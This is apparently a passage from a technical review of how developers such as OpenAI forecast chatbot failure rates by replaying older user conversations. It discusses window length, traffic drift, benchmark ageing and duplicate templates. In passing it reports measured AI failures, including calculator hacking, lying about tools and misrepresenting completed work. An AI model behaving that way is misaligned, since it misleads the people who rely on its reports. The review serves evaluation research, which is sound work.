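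For ChatGPT, OpenAI has also changed how it reads the forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) admitted to sometimes significant biases in the simulated rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore compares two simulations, one of the candidate and one of the current model, both on the current model's conversations. If the environment inflates or deflates both rates by the same factor, the factor cancels. A developer can then forecast the new live rate as

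current live rate × (candidate's simulated rate/current model's simulated rate).

The GPT-5.4 study allows a rough check of this formula, because it lists simulated rates for both models in nine disallowed-content categories. Applying the correction lowers the median error from a factor of 1.5 to 1.25, compared with 1.4 for the previous-rate baseline in the same categories. The sample is small, but it suggests that the simulation predicts changes in rates better than the rates themselves.

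The correction also helps with drift, because the ratio may stay stable while both rates change, like the difference between two models in Han and colleagues' method. If it does, the ratio can be estimated from a longer window than either rate, provided that the live rate it multiplies is recent.

No one has yet shown how accurate the corrected forecasts are. OpenAI reports that replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations gave a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But it could not fairly check the forecasts it had made for GPT-5.5, because the simulation had changed too much. An evaluator who keeps improving a measurement loses the comparable results needed to validate it, and so needs to rerun the old version alongside the new one at least once.

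### A long window or a recent one

Williams and colleagues chose a long window because it covers a wider range of conversations and depends less on the season. A more recent window, however, should better resemble the traffic the new model will receive. They then checked how much the weekly failure rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had changed over time. They excluded GPT-5.4, because its data covered too short a period, and any week with less than half the usual number of conversations.

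The researchers compared how much each failure rate varied within one model's deployment with how much it changed from one model to the next. At the median across categories, the variation within a deployment was larger, but above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger. The researchers conclude cautiously that using only the most recent traffic may reduce the error. OpenAI's summary of the study states more firmly that using the most recent data can mitigate the problem.

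This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment, as the researchers note. If those changes caused most of the weekly variation, using a recent window would do little to improve a replay, because the candidate model writes all the responses anew.

Some of the variation must also be due to chance. If GPT-5's 200,000 conversations were spread evenly over its 97 days, each week had about 14,000. The model produced hateful content in 11.4 of every 100,000 responses, or fewer than two cases a week. Even if the true rate never changed, about two or three of the 14 weeks would have no cases and about one would have four or more. The study plots error bars on the weekly rates but does not mention correcting the comparison for noise, which affects single weeks much more than whole deployments. The weekly rates of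 common failures are more reliable. At GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, 27,000 conversations a week would contain about 72 cases, and chance would move the weekly rate by only about 12%.

If failure rates swing from week to week around a stable level, a long window is better because it averages out the swings. A recent window is better only if the rates drift, meaning that they move away from that level and stay away. With daily fluctuations of 50%, the earlier formula for scarce grading gives a best window of about 6 days if the underlying rate drifts by 5% a day, and about 50 days if it drifts by 0.2%. The second figure is almost exactly the window the researchers used for GPT-5.2. Telling the two cases apart requires checking whether failure rates are more similar in neighbouring weeks than in weeks that are far apart, which the published comparison does not report.

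The researchers could test this more directly, because they already have GPT-5.4's responses to dated GPT-5.2 conversations. They could group these responses by date and check whether the rates of unwanted behavior in late January are closer than the December rates to those in GPT-5.4's own conversations. The last two weeks of January would contain about 54,000 conversations. At GPT-5.2's rates, these would include about 145 cases of fabricated facts, enough to draw some conclusions, but only about 10 cases of hate, which is too few.

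Even a long window protects against seasonal change only if it includes a season comparable to the forecast period. The GPT-5.2 window ran from mid-December to the end of January, so it included Christmas and New Year, when many schools and offices close, but the forecast was for two weeks in mid-March. Those 52 days may not resemble March any better than the last week of January does.

For this forecast, the window's end date mattered more than its length. The middle of the full GPT-5.2 window lies about 73 days before the middle of the measurement period. Using only the last week of January would have cut this gap to 50 days, and using the last week before the release would have cut it to 18, although OpenAI needs some of that time to replay and grade the conversations before it decides on the release. Public conversations from 2023 and 2024 (the WildChat collection) gave an average error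 factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for OpenAI's recent traffic. An old sample therefore still has some value, but a developer with live traffic need not accept a ten-week gap.

### What an adaptive window would need

Williams and colleagues did not test an adaptive window. Their live weekly rates are the wrong input for a pre-release forecast, even though Han and colleagues designed their adaptive-window rule for batches of results from successive periods. The weekly rates reflect changes in the old model's failures and in its system prompt. The candidate may fail on different conversations, so its failure rate may drift when the old model's does not, or stay stable when the old model's drifts.

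The rule should use the candidate model's simulated failure rate for each week of old conversations, with the same system prompt and grader version throughout. OpenAI already has most of what this requires. The sampling dates refer to the last user message in each conversation, so the researchers can sort the responses by week. They would still need to check that the simulated environment is equally faithful for old and new conversations. If old web searches replay badly, the rule may shorten the window even though users' requests have not changed. Shortening it would still be sensible, but would not be evidence of prompt shift.

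The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose that GPT-5.2's 52 days supply seven full weekly batches of 27,000 conversations, and that the overall error level is 0.1. In Han and colleagues' rule, the part of the noise allowance that covers the range of possible values is then about 60 per 100,000 for a single week, which is more than the whole failure rate in 15 of the 20 categories. For fabricated facts, one of the most common failures, the rule would detect a change in the final week only if the rate rose from about 220 to about 530 per 100,000. For most of the other categories, it would keep all seven weeks, leaving the developer with the same long window as before.

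The GPT-5.4 sample was much denser, with 700,000 conversations in 15 days, or about 330,000 a week. At that density, the rule would detect a one-week jump in fabricated facts from about 260 to 320. For a rarer failure such as hate, the rate would have to jump from about 15 to 39, roughly the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Sampling at that density for seven weeks would mean grading 2.3 million responses, nearly twice as many conversations as the whole study used.

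Each of the 20 categories would also get its own window. The developer can still draw a single sample over a long period, then use a different length of it for each category during analysis. Starting with a long sample avoids the extra replaying needed to extend a short one. The drawback is that fewer of the graded responses come from the latest weeks. With 200,000 gradings spread over 52 days, only about 54,000 fall in the last two weeks, and an estimate from those alone has almost twice the statistical error of one based on 200,000 gradings from those two weeks.

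ChatGPT has enough recent traffic for OpenAI to draw its whole sample from the last two weeks. Two full weeks would include weekdays and weekends, so older weeks would be worth grading only if they added kinds of conversation that the last two lack. With little extra grading, OpenAI could check for these by taking most of its sample from the last two weeks and replaying a smaller sample from each earlier month. It could leave the older samples out of its estimate if their failure rate was clearly different, but they may still reveal kinds of failure that are absent from the recent sample.

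Outsiders cannot yet tell whether OpenAI has moved to a more recent window. The GPT-5.6 card states which model's conversations OpenAI replayed and how it filtered them, but not when they took place.

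## How fast old benchmark results lose their value

The conversations that OpenAI replayed were about ten weeks older, on average, than the period it wanted to forecast, and nobody has measured how much that gap reduced the forecast's accuracy. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured this loss for ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for scoring and comparing models. They took questions with known dates, kept each model fixed, and checked how well its score on questions from one period predicted its score on questions from a later period.

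### One model, questions from many years

Thomas and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families. They tested the six Qwen3 models again with their "thinking" mode on, for a total of 19 models. Each of the 12 datasets spans 7 to 21 years. The tasks include answering questions about news and medicine, classifying patents, matching legal citations and rating the severity of software flaws. The researchers scored every model year by year on all 12 datasets and month by month on ten.

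They also ran two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Luna, on two of the datasets. On StreamingQA, a set of questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, both models did better on later years. On SCIDOCA, where models fill in missing citations in scientific papers from 2012 to 2025, both did worse on later years. Since the models didn't change, the StreamingQA questions must have become easier and the SCIDOCA questions harder.

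Thomas and colleagues don't explain the opposite trends, but the way the two tests work suggests possible causes. In StreamingQA, a model must recall facts without looking anything up. The web probably has more text about the events of 2019 than about those of 2008, so the models may have seen the later facts more often in training. In SCIDOCA, the model chooses each missing citation from nearly all the works that the paper cites. If newer papers have longer reference lists, the choice gets harder. With 40 candidates instead of 20, for example, the chance that a random guess is right falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 40. Both explanations are guesses, but comparing only papers with equally long reference lists would be an easy way to test the second.

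### How error grows with age

The study measures how results age by using a model's score from one year as the forecast for a later year. With a lag of three years, for example, the score on questions from 2019 is the forecast for 2022. The forecast errors grew steadily as the lag rose from one year to eight, and the monthly errors also grew steadily as the lag rose from one month to 48. There was no sudden change that would mark a cutoff age for old results.

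Over the 48 months, the 90th-percentile forecast error rose by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, more than the typical error did. The risk of an occasional large error therefore grows as the results someone relies on age, even if most forecasts still look accurate.

How fast results age depends heavily on the subject. Results on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems, age much faster than results on the 12 main datasets. The average error in forecasting the next month's score was about 8 points with month-old results and 19 points with year-old ones, an increase of roughly a point per month. In a separate experiment, Thomas and colleagues used dated evaluations to choose between two ways of selecting training data. The latest yearly evaluation picked the better one in 97% of cases. On general web text, a five-year-old evaluation was right only 51% of the time, about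 the same as chance. On medical and scientific papers, old evaluations worked about as well as new ones.

### Forecasting instead of choosing a window

Most published benchmarks report one average over all their questions, whatever the dates. In the study this is the historical mean, a window that covers everything. At the other extreme is persistence, which uses only the latest period. (OpenAI's previous-rate baseline is also a persistence forecast, but there the model changed as well as the inputs.)

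Simple exponential smoothing lies between the two. The textbook section *7.1 Simple exponential smoothing* gives the forecast for the next period as

α × (latest score) + α(1 − α) × (the score before it) + α(1 − α)² × (the one before that) + …,

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, the latest score has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. This is a soft window, like the fading factors described earlier. A simple average over the last

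k = 2/α − 1

periods has the same average age and the same amount of noise. So α = 0.2 corresponds to a window of nine periods, and α = 1 is persistence.

Forecasters usually pick the α that would have predicted the past scores best, so the effective length of the window depends on the data. Improving on this by letting α change over time is difficult. Gardner's *Exponential Smoothing*, a review of research since 1985, describes one adaptive method as the first to show a credible improvement over a fixed α.

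*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer, with 120 million parameters, trained once on a large collection of real and artificial time series. The model forecasts how a new series will continue, with a range of likely values, without being fitted to that series. It can also read related series together. On 110 components of German consumer prices, it roughly matched the classical methods when it forecast each component alone and beat them when it forecast related components jointly. A developer who tracks 20 kinds of failure could try the same approach, though nobody seems to have done so yet.

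The table gives the average error of each method in forecasting the next period's score, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Method | Yearly | Monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all history | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.5 |
| Latest period only (persistence) | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.8 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.5 |

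Compared with averaging all history, persistence cut the error by 35% on yearly data, 20% on monthly data and 45% on LiveCodeBench. A model may have seen LiveCodeBench's older programming problems in training, which would inflate its old scores. When Thomas and colleagues used only months after each model's training cutoff, persistence still cut the error by 39%. They had only 12 months to forecast on LiveCodeBench, though, so the small differences among the last four methods mean little there.

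On yearly data, extending a straight line through past scores gave much worse forecasts than persistence. The scores changed, but apparently not in one direction for long enough for the trend to predict them well.

### Why one year was enough and one month was not

In their appendices, Thomas and colleagues report no results for fixed windows between one period and the whole history, or for adaptive windows. They cite the adaptive rolling window of Han and colleagues as the closest earlier work but do not test it. Their results show that using the latest year works better than pooling the whole history, but not that one year is the best length.

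Of the methods compared, exponential smoothing is the closest to a medium-length window. Its error was slightly larger than that of persistence on yearly data but 21% smaller on monthly data, so the best window for monthly forecasts is probably longer than a month and much shorter than the full history.

Sample size explains most of this. Nine of the 12 datasets average at least 5,000 questions a year. If a model answers 70% of 10,000 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about 0.46 points. Chance alone would then make two successive years differ by about 0.5 points on average, a quarter of persistence's actual error of 2.00 points. Most of the remaining error must be drift, and including older years would add more drift.

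Monthly samples are much smaller, averaging about 400 to 1,400 questions in eight of the ten monthly datasets. With 800 questions and the same 70% score, two months would differ by about 1.8 points by chance, slightly more than persistence's error of 1.74. Even a forecast equal to the model's true score would miss the next measured score by about 1.3 points, close to Chronos-2's error of 1.34. The comparison is rough because some of the datasets give partial credit, which makes scores less noisy. But it suggests that the better monthly methods won mainly by averaging out noise, as a longer window would.

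The best window length also depends on the goal. Han and colleagues estimate a model's present error, while Thomas and colleagues forecast its error in the next period. If a score drifts steadily by D per period, the average over the last k periods lags (k − 1)/2 × D behind the present and (k + 1)/2 × D behind the next period. Drift therefore adds more error to a forecast, which favors a shorter window. The forecast errors in the table include noise in the score the methods were trying to predict, so they overstate how far each method was from the model's true performance.

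### Picking the better model

Benchmarks also help developers choose between models. Thomas and colleagues drew every possible shortlist of a given size from their 19 models, picked the model with the highest forecast score from each, and checked whether it came first in the next period. On yearly data, persistence and Chronos-2 picked the best model more often than the historical mean did. They also made roughly half as many bad choices, meaning models that scored more than two points below the best one.

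Selecting models by their historical mean failed worst on a dataset of scientific paper titles to be sorted by subject. This method picked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in all 11 test years, although the thinking version of Qwen3-32B was the best model in ten of them. Llama had been ahead on the older titles, which still dominated the average.

On monthly data, however, persistence picked the best model less often than the historical mean did, even though its forecasts were more accurate. Suppose model A has averaged 70% over the years and model B 68%. Last month's questions were unusually hard, and A scored 62% and B 63%. This month A scores 62% and B 61%. Persistence is off by an average of one point and the historical mean by 7.5 points, but persistence picks B and the historical mean correctly picks A. Raising or lowering every model's forecast by the same amount doesn't change their order.

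To see how much this mattered, Thomas and colleagues subtracted from each forecast error the average error of all 19 models on the same dataset in the same period, leaving only the part that can change the ranking. Persistence's monthly advantage over the historical mean shrank from 20% to 3%, while Chronos-2's shrank from 38% to 23%. On yearly data, persistence still had a 26% advantage.

This explains why persistence lost nearly all its advantage in monthly rankings, but not why it did worse than the historical mean. It probably did worse because single months are noisy. The noise reorders models that are nearly tied, and a longer window would average it out.

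### What carries over to safety

None of the 12 datasets measures misbehaviour. The two on software flaws test security knowledge, and a model that rates a flaw wrongly has made a mistake, not broken its developer's rules. Data on failure rates probably also become less useful with age. The finding that the latest year's data work well on their own is less likely to hold for failure rates, because it depends on having thousands of informative answers in each period.

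Suppose a developer grades 10,000 responses a year for a failure that occurs 35 times in 100,000. One year of data contains 3.5 failures on average, so the estimated rate has a relative standard error of 53%. Averaging five years cuts this to 24%, but the data are two years older on average. If the rate changes steadily, the five-year average still estimates the present rate better than the latest year alone, unless the change exceeds about 24% a year. For a forecast of next year's rate, the limit is about 17%. On a benchmark where the model gets 70% right, the latest year gives the better estimate of present performance once the score moves by 0.2 percentage points a year.

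Among tests that use inputs from known dates, the closest to a safety evaluation is on hate speech. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models label Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as hateful or not. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and most other models also got worse at finding hateful posts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suspect that the models rely on outdated associations, such as reading "gammon" as ham when it has become a political insult.

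The paper's own results point to a simpler cause for much of the decline, a fall in the share of posts that were hateful. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on hateful posts every year, presumably because it labelled everything harmless. A model that does this has an F1 on harmless posts of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of posts that are harmless. Its scores imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% in 2017 to 29% in 2022. If GPT-4o had caught the same proportion of hateful posts and wrongly flagged the same proportion of harmless ones in both years, its F1 on hateful posts would still have fallen to about 0.64. The changed mix therefore accounts for about four fifths of the decline. An evaluator who sees a score drift should check the mix of inputs before concluding that the model copes badly with new language.

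Safety benchmarks also lose value because models change while the prompts stay the same. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, gives three reasons: developers correct their models' responses to known prompts, the prompts leak into training data, and attackers invent new methods. Replayed conversations can have the same leakage problem if the candidate model was trained on the older ones.

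In *AIR-BENCH Live*, Naphade (2026) rewrote the prompts of a 2024 safety benchmark and ran 14 models on both versions. On a scale where 1 means a model refused every harmful request, the average score fell by 0.06. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, and from second to seventh place among the 12 models whose providers' filters had not blocked every prompt. The age of the old prompts explains only part of these changes, because the new prompts were written with a different method and half of them add an appeal to authority. Still, a ranking based on the 2024 prompts puts Kimi K2 well ahead of models that did better on the new ones.

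Few benchmark developers seem to keep their prompts up to date. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had built safety benchmarks. Four had never updated theirs, and the fifth estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes. Five interviews are weak evidence about the field as a whole, but an expiry date is a sensible idea. A developer with results from known dates could calculate one from how quickly the error grows as results age. On LiveCodeBench, for example, someone who accepts an average error of 12 points could use results up to about five months old.

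## How real chatbot conversations change, and where drift models fail

Chatbot users change both their questions and their tasks over time, whereas only the questions in a benchmark change from year to year. Much of the public evidence on how chatbot use changes comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI models that begins in spring 2023. The conversations come from people who agreed to their release and got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The first version holds about a million conversations up to May 2024, and a later one, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025.

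### Older and newer prompts in WildChat

Seegmiller and Preum took 479,000 English opening prompts from the first version, leaving out exact duplicates. They split the prompts by date into 12 equal batches, which they call months. They also grouped prompts by place and by type of user (how early they had joined and how many prompts they sent a day). From these groups they built 192 pairs of prompt sets to compare.

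MAUVE scores the similarity of two sets of prompts from 0 to 1. It converts each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, groups similar prompts into clusters, and compares how often each cluster occurs in the two sets. Two random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 on average. Prompts from different times averaged 0.54, and the score fell as the time between them grew.

Seegmiller and Preum also tested whether the differences affect a model. They fine-tuned three small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on one set of prompts and the matching OpenAI responses. They then compared each model with a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts like those in the test, and GPT-4o judged which response was better.

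| Prompts differ in | Comparisons | MAUVE | Lost to the twin | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The paper's headline figure, a "73% average loss", is the average of the three loss rates in this table, which give the share of head-to-head contests that the mismatched models lost. It does not measure a fall in accuracy, and none of the models tested were deployed ones. When the mismatch was in time alone, the mismatched model lost about 54% of the contests that had a winner, so older prompts were only slightly worse training material. This comparison was a mild one, because both models trained on everything up to some date, so their training pools overlapped.

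The score of 0.05 for places suggests that prompts from Pennsylvania and Massachusetts are almost entirely different. In the paper's examples, both Pennsylvania prompts ask for scripts about American college sports, and both Massachusetts prompts ask for a "vividly detailed" story. Each pair looks like the work of one prolific user, so the score may mostly reflect differences between a few heavy users rather than between the two states' residents.

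None of this measures a failure rate, so an evaluator still needs to know how well old conversations predict present failures.

### What old conversations still tell

Williams and colleagues tested this by replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. With average errors, a true rate of 20 per 100,000 would be estimated as about 49 or 8 using WildChat (a factor of 2.44) and as about 35 or 11 using recent ChatGPT traffic (a factor of 1.75). The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would have a given failure less often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

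The difference between 2.44 and 1.75 can't be attributed to ageing alone. WildChat is about two years older than the traffic it stood in for, but it also has different users, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies in its conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat's users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users. Even among people who used WildChat on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 22% of conversations, compared with 3.5% for the equivalent group on Copilot. A developer's own two-year-old logs might well do better than WildChat did.

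Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a similar test on five OpenAI models, using old WildChat conversations to estimate failure rates. The estimates broadly preserved the order of failures from rare to common, and 95% of them fell within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. The estimates were least accurate for six kinds of failure linked to agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools), such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work.

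Sheahan and Carroll report errors for these six that are about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight forms of misalignment, which include these six. It is still believable that the errors are larger for these six. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

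An outside auditor can therefore use conversations this old to learn which failures are common and roughly how common they are. The auditor can't use them to show reliably that a rate has doubled, and can learn little from them about agents.

### How fast topics drift

Company logs give better evidence of how fast a mainstream chatbot's traffic changes. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a model to classify messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. The last column of the table converts each yearly change into a steady monthly one.

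| Topic | Share in mid-2024 | Share a year later | Relative change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% | −3% |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 0 |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | +5% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | −7% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% | +11% |

Over the same year, daily messages grew almost sixfold, and the share unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to 73%. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which uses WildChat, also found that use broadened towards conversational and personal topics.

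If a failure occurred only in technical help conversations, and at the same rate there all year, it would have become about 0.24% rarer across all conversations each day. With daily fluctuations of 50%, the earlier formula for scarce grading then gives a best window of about 44 days. For a failure that occurred only in information-seeking conversations, the formula gives about 61 days.

These figures are close to the 52 days of GPT-5.2 traffic that OpenAI used, so steady topic drift is a weak argument for a one-week window. It also would not have hurt OpenAI's forecast much. Drift of 0.24% a day changes a rate by about 16% over the forecast's ten-week gap, which is small compared with the median error of a factor of 1.5.

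Smaller categories can change faster. Hicke and Tomlinson report that requests to go to a particular website fell from 5.3% of Bing Copilot conversations to 1.7% between April and September 2024. That is about 18% a month, and at that rate the same formula gives a window of a little over three weeks. The ChatGPT topics are also very broad. The writing topic, for example, includes both translating a menu and drafting a legal complaint, and a model may fail far more often on one than on the other.

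Window methods handle steady drift best. Real traffic also violates their other assumptions, and changing the window length fixes only some of the resulting problems.

### Copies and heavy users

Every method described so far assumes independent observations. To see how far WildChat-4.8M departs from this assumption, Hicke and Tomlinson looked for templates, 500-character openings that at least 100 conversations share word for word. They found 774, which together account for 39% of the collection. The most common one sets up a chatbot persona for a gaming group and occurs 200,698 times, in 6.3% of all conversations. Others are requests to label names in financial texts or to decide whether a text is a job advertisement. They seem to come from programs taking advantage of free access.

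Nine of the ten most common templates arrived in intense bursts after September 2024. Removing the templates eliminated only a little more than half of the surge, so Hicke and Tomlinson left all data after September 2024 out of their main analysis.

The template counts imply about 3.2 million conversations in total. If every copy of a template produced the same result, these would carry no more information about a failure rate than about 150 independent conversations, mainly because of the two largest templates. Real copies share only an opening, so their results will differ, but even a 1% correlation between copies' results would reduce the effective sample to about 15,000.

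A single template can also dominate the estimate. If a model failed on 1% of the copies of the most common template, those failures would add 63 per 100,000 to the overall failure rate. That is nearly twice GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking, and it would disappear once someone switched off the program sending the template.

A shorter window makes this problem worse, because a single burst can fill most of it. Grouping conversations by source is the better remedy. The copies and their failures are real, so they should keep their weight in the estimate, but the evaluator should calculate the margin of error from the differences between groups and not treat each conversation as separate evidence. Grouping also saves work, because a few hundred graded copies may be enough to estimate the failure rate on a large template, which leaves more grading effort for varied conversations. Reporting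 the overall rate with and without the largest groups would show readers how much the result depends on them.

Templates probably make up much less than 39% of ChatGPT traffic. The 39% figure comes from a free service without a login, which attracts automated use, and OpenAI's simulations leave out the API, where most automated programs would normally run. A developer who evaluates API traffic would likely see far more repetition.

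The spread of a template can also look like drift. One of Seegmiller and Preum's examples of a typical later prompt is a template for having the model write instructions for Midjourney, an image generator. Hicke and Tomlinson found that template 145,547 times. Removing exact duplicates doesn't eliminate it, because each copy can end with a different request. Part of the change Seegmiller and Preum measured over time may therefore come from this one template.

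### Jumps at launches

The known-drift formula assumes that change comes in small steps, but the share of ChatGPT requests involving images spiked in April 2025, after OpenAI released new image-generation features, and then settled well above its old level. Chatterji and colleagues plot averages over 28 days, so the real jump must have been sharper than their chart shows. An evaluator could have learned almost nothing about failures in the new kind of request from data collected before the launch. A window covering a month on either side of the launch would have averaged two different patterns of use.

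Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, found a similar episode in 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025. Creating art and designs ranked third or fourth among uses on desktop computers for two months, then dropped out of the top ten. They suspect a link to public interest in image generation at the time. On phones, the same use stayed in the top ten until September. So in the first weeks after a jump, a developer can't tell whether the new requests will last.

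A shorter window does help here. If the developer caused the jump, the window should begin at the launch. Jumps caused by outside events or fashions have no known start date, but the developer can detect them much sooner from the mix of topics than from failure rates.

Suppose a developer has classified 10,000 conversations a day for a month when image requests jump from 2% to 7%. Even with its rigorous threshold, ADWIN detects the change after about 3,400 new conversations, less than a day's worth. In the earlier example, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 11 to 35 per 100,000 took 18 to 45 days, even with the more sensitive threshold. Classifying a conversation by topic also requires no replay.

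It would make sense to look for jumps in topics and use their dates when choosing a window for rare failures. But cutting every window at every jump would waste data. For example, after a surge in image requests, the developer can reweight last month's tax questions and collect fresh data only for images.

### Weekends and school terms

Chatbot use also varies by time of day, day of the week and time of year. In August 2025, Copilot users talked more about programming than games on weekdays, and more about games than programming at weekends. The pattern was regular enough for Costa-Gomes and colleagues to identify the weekdays from it. On desktop computers, work and careers were the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., while religion and philosophy rose in the rankings during the night. Conversations about relationships spiked on Valentine's Day. In the summer months, science and language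 learning fell and entertainment rose.

These results are rankings, so they don't show how far the shares moved. A topic can drop several places whether its share fell by half or by a tenth of a percentage point. Nine months of data also can't establish a yearly cycle. Copilot use was moving away from programming and towards social topics over the whole period, and some of the summer change may be part of that trend. School holidays are a natural explanation, but checking it would require data from a second summer.

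A window made of whole weeks accounts for the weekly cycle, but an adaptive method that works day by day may not select one. On a Saturday, it can classify the change since Friday as drift and discard the working week. It can also select a window from Tuesday to Thursday, which leaves out the weekend. Treating each week as one period prevents both errors but slows the response to real jumps.

For yearly cycles, a seasonal sample is more efficient than a window that reaches back a full year, and a shorter window doesn't help. The developer can take the seasonal change from last year's logs and apply it to this year's level. Suppose schoolwork rose from 8% of conversations last August to 12% last September, and is at 10% this August. The same relative rise gives a forecast of 15% for this September. The developer can estimate the failure rate on schoolwork from recent conversations, unless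 term time brings kinds of assignments that August lacks. In that case, last September's conversations are worth replaying.

Data from a single earlier year covers the yearly cycle only once, and it may be a poor guide to a service whose traffic has since grown sixfold. Simpler methods are enough for one-day events such as Valentine's Day, because the developer knows the date and can test relationship prompts beforehand.

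### Users who respond to the model

The drift models assume that change happens regardless of which model is in service. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, studies the opposite case, in which a model's predictions change the data it later receives. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that a model θ receives once deployed, so changing the model also changes the distribution.

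A chatbot developer wants to know how often a new model will fail in the conversations it attracts, but replaying logged conversations measures how often it fails in those the old model attracted. The two failure rates differ by at most the total variation distance between the two sets of conversations, which is the share of conversations that would have to change to turn one set into the other. No choice of window removes this difference, because every logged conversation took place with an earlier model.

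The limit is also too loose to be useful for rare failures. If a new model changed 1% of conversations, the failure rate could in principle move by up to 1,000 per 100,000 conversations, so the actual effect has to be measured.

There is some evidence that users do respond. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that individual participants' topics grew steadily more diverse, with a marked rise after the release of GPT-4o, though a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new model from everything else that changed that spring. Participants also raised more sensitive subjects over time, such as health and mental health. This shift matters for safety because a failure does more harm in a conversation about suicide than in one about recipes. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who had joined ChatGPT in the same quarter sent more messages as time went on. They attribute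 this partly to better models and partly to users slowly discovering what existing models could do.

Hicke and Tomlinson found much less adaptation. They followed about 12,000 Bing Copilot users for up to six months in 2024. Individual habits barely changed, and users tried 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject as time passed. Copilot's overall traffic changed about three times as much as individual users did, because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users.

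The two sets of findings are hard to fully reconcile. They cover different products and periods, and a group's average can shift because some users leave or become more active, even if no one's habits change. If newcomers cause most of the drift, a developer can measure failure rates separately for new and established users and reweight them as the user base grows. On ChatGPT, that approach would have missed most of the shift away from work, because the share of non-work messages among the earliest users closely tracked the share among all users.

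In the best direct measurement, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4's simulated failure rates on old and new conversations differed by a factor of at most about 2.5. That difference includes ordinary drift as well as any response to the new model. The result is fairly reassuring for a release that resembles its predecessor, but it comes from only one release.

A staged release would separate the two effects. The developer gives the candidate model to a small random group of users and compares their conversations with everyone else's from the same weeks. Season, news and fashion affect both groups alike, so any systematic difference comes from the model. The developer can also replay both sets of conversations through the candidate to see whether the difference affects its failures. A two-week trial will miss habits that take months to form, so the comparison should continue after the full release if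 the developer can keep a group on the old model.

### Requests that no old log contains

A new ability can cause new failures on old requests. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1, long after people had typed the prompts in WildChat's first version. When Sheahan and Carroll replayed those prompts, they still found it at a rate similar to the one in live traffic. Old conversations were enough to expose the problem because people had been asking chatbots for calculations since 2023, and only the model's use of a browser to do them was new.

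Other failures appear only with requests that nobody would have made before. Few people in 2023 asked a chatbot to work through the night on a company's software, because chatbots couldn't do it. Lengthening the window doesn't add such requests, and shortening it doesn't help either if the ability is new. Nor does sampling risky conversations more heavily, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because a sample can only include prompts that exist. They list new tools and connections to other services among the changes that can make recent traffic a poor guide.

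The relevant requests may also be in another product's logs. Technical help on ChatGPT fell from 12% of messages to 5% in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers moved to the API and to coding agents such as Codex. OpenAI's ChatGPT sample excludes both. A developer who saw fewer coding failures in that sample might conclude that the risk had shrunk, when it had only moved with the users to other products. The remedy is to sample each product separately and weight the results by its share of use.

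Where no log exists, the developer has to design new tests. Staff can try the new ability in their own work, which is how OpenAI found the unexpected failures of its long-running model. Testers can also write tasks that use it and run them with simulated tools, so mistakes do no damage.

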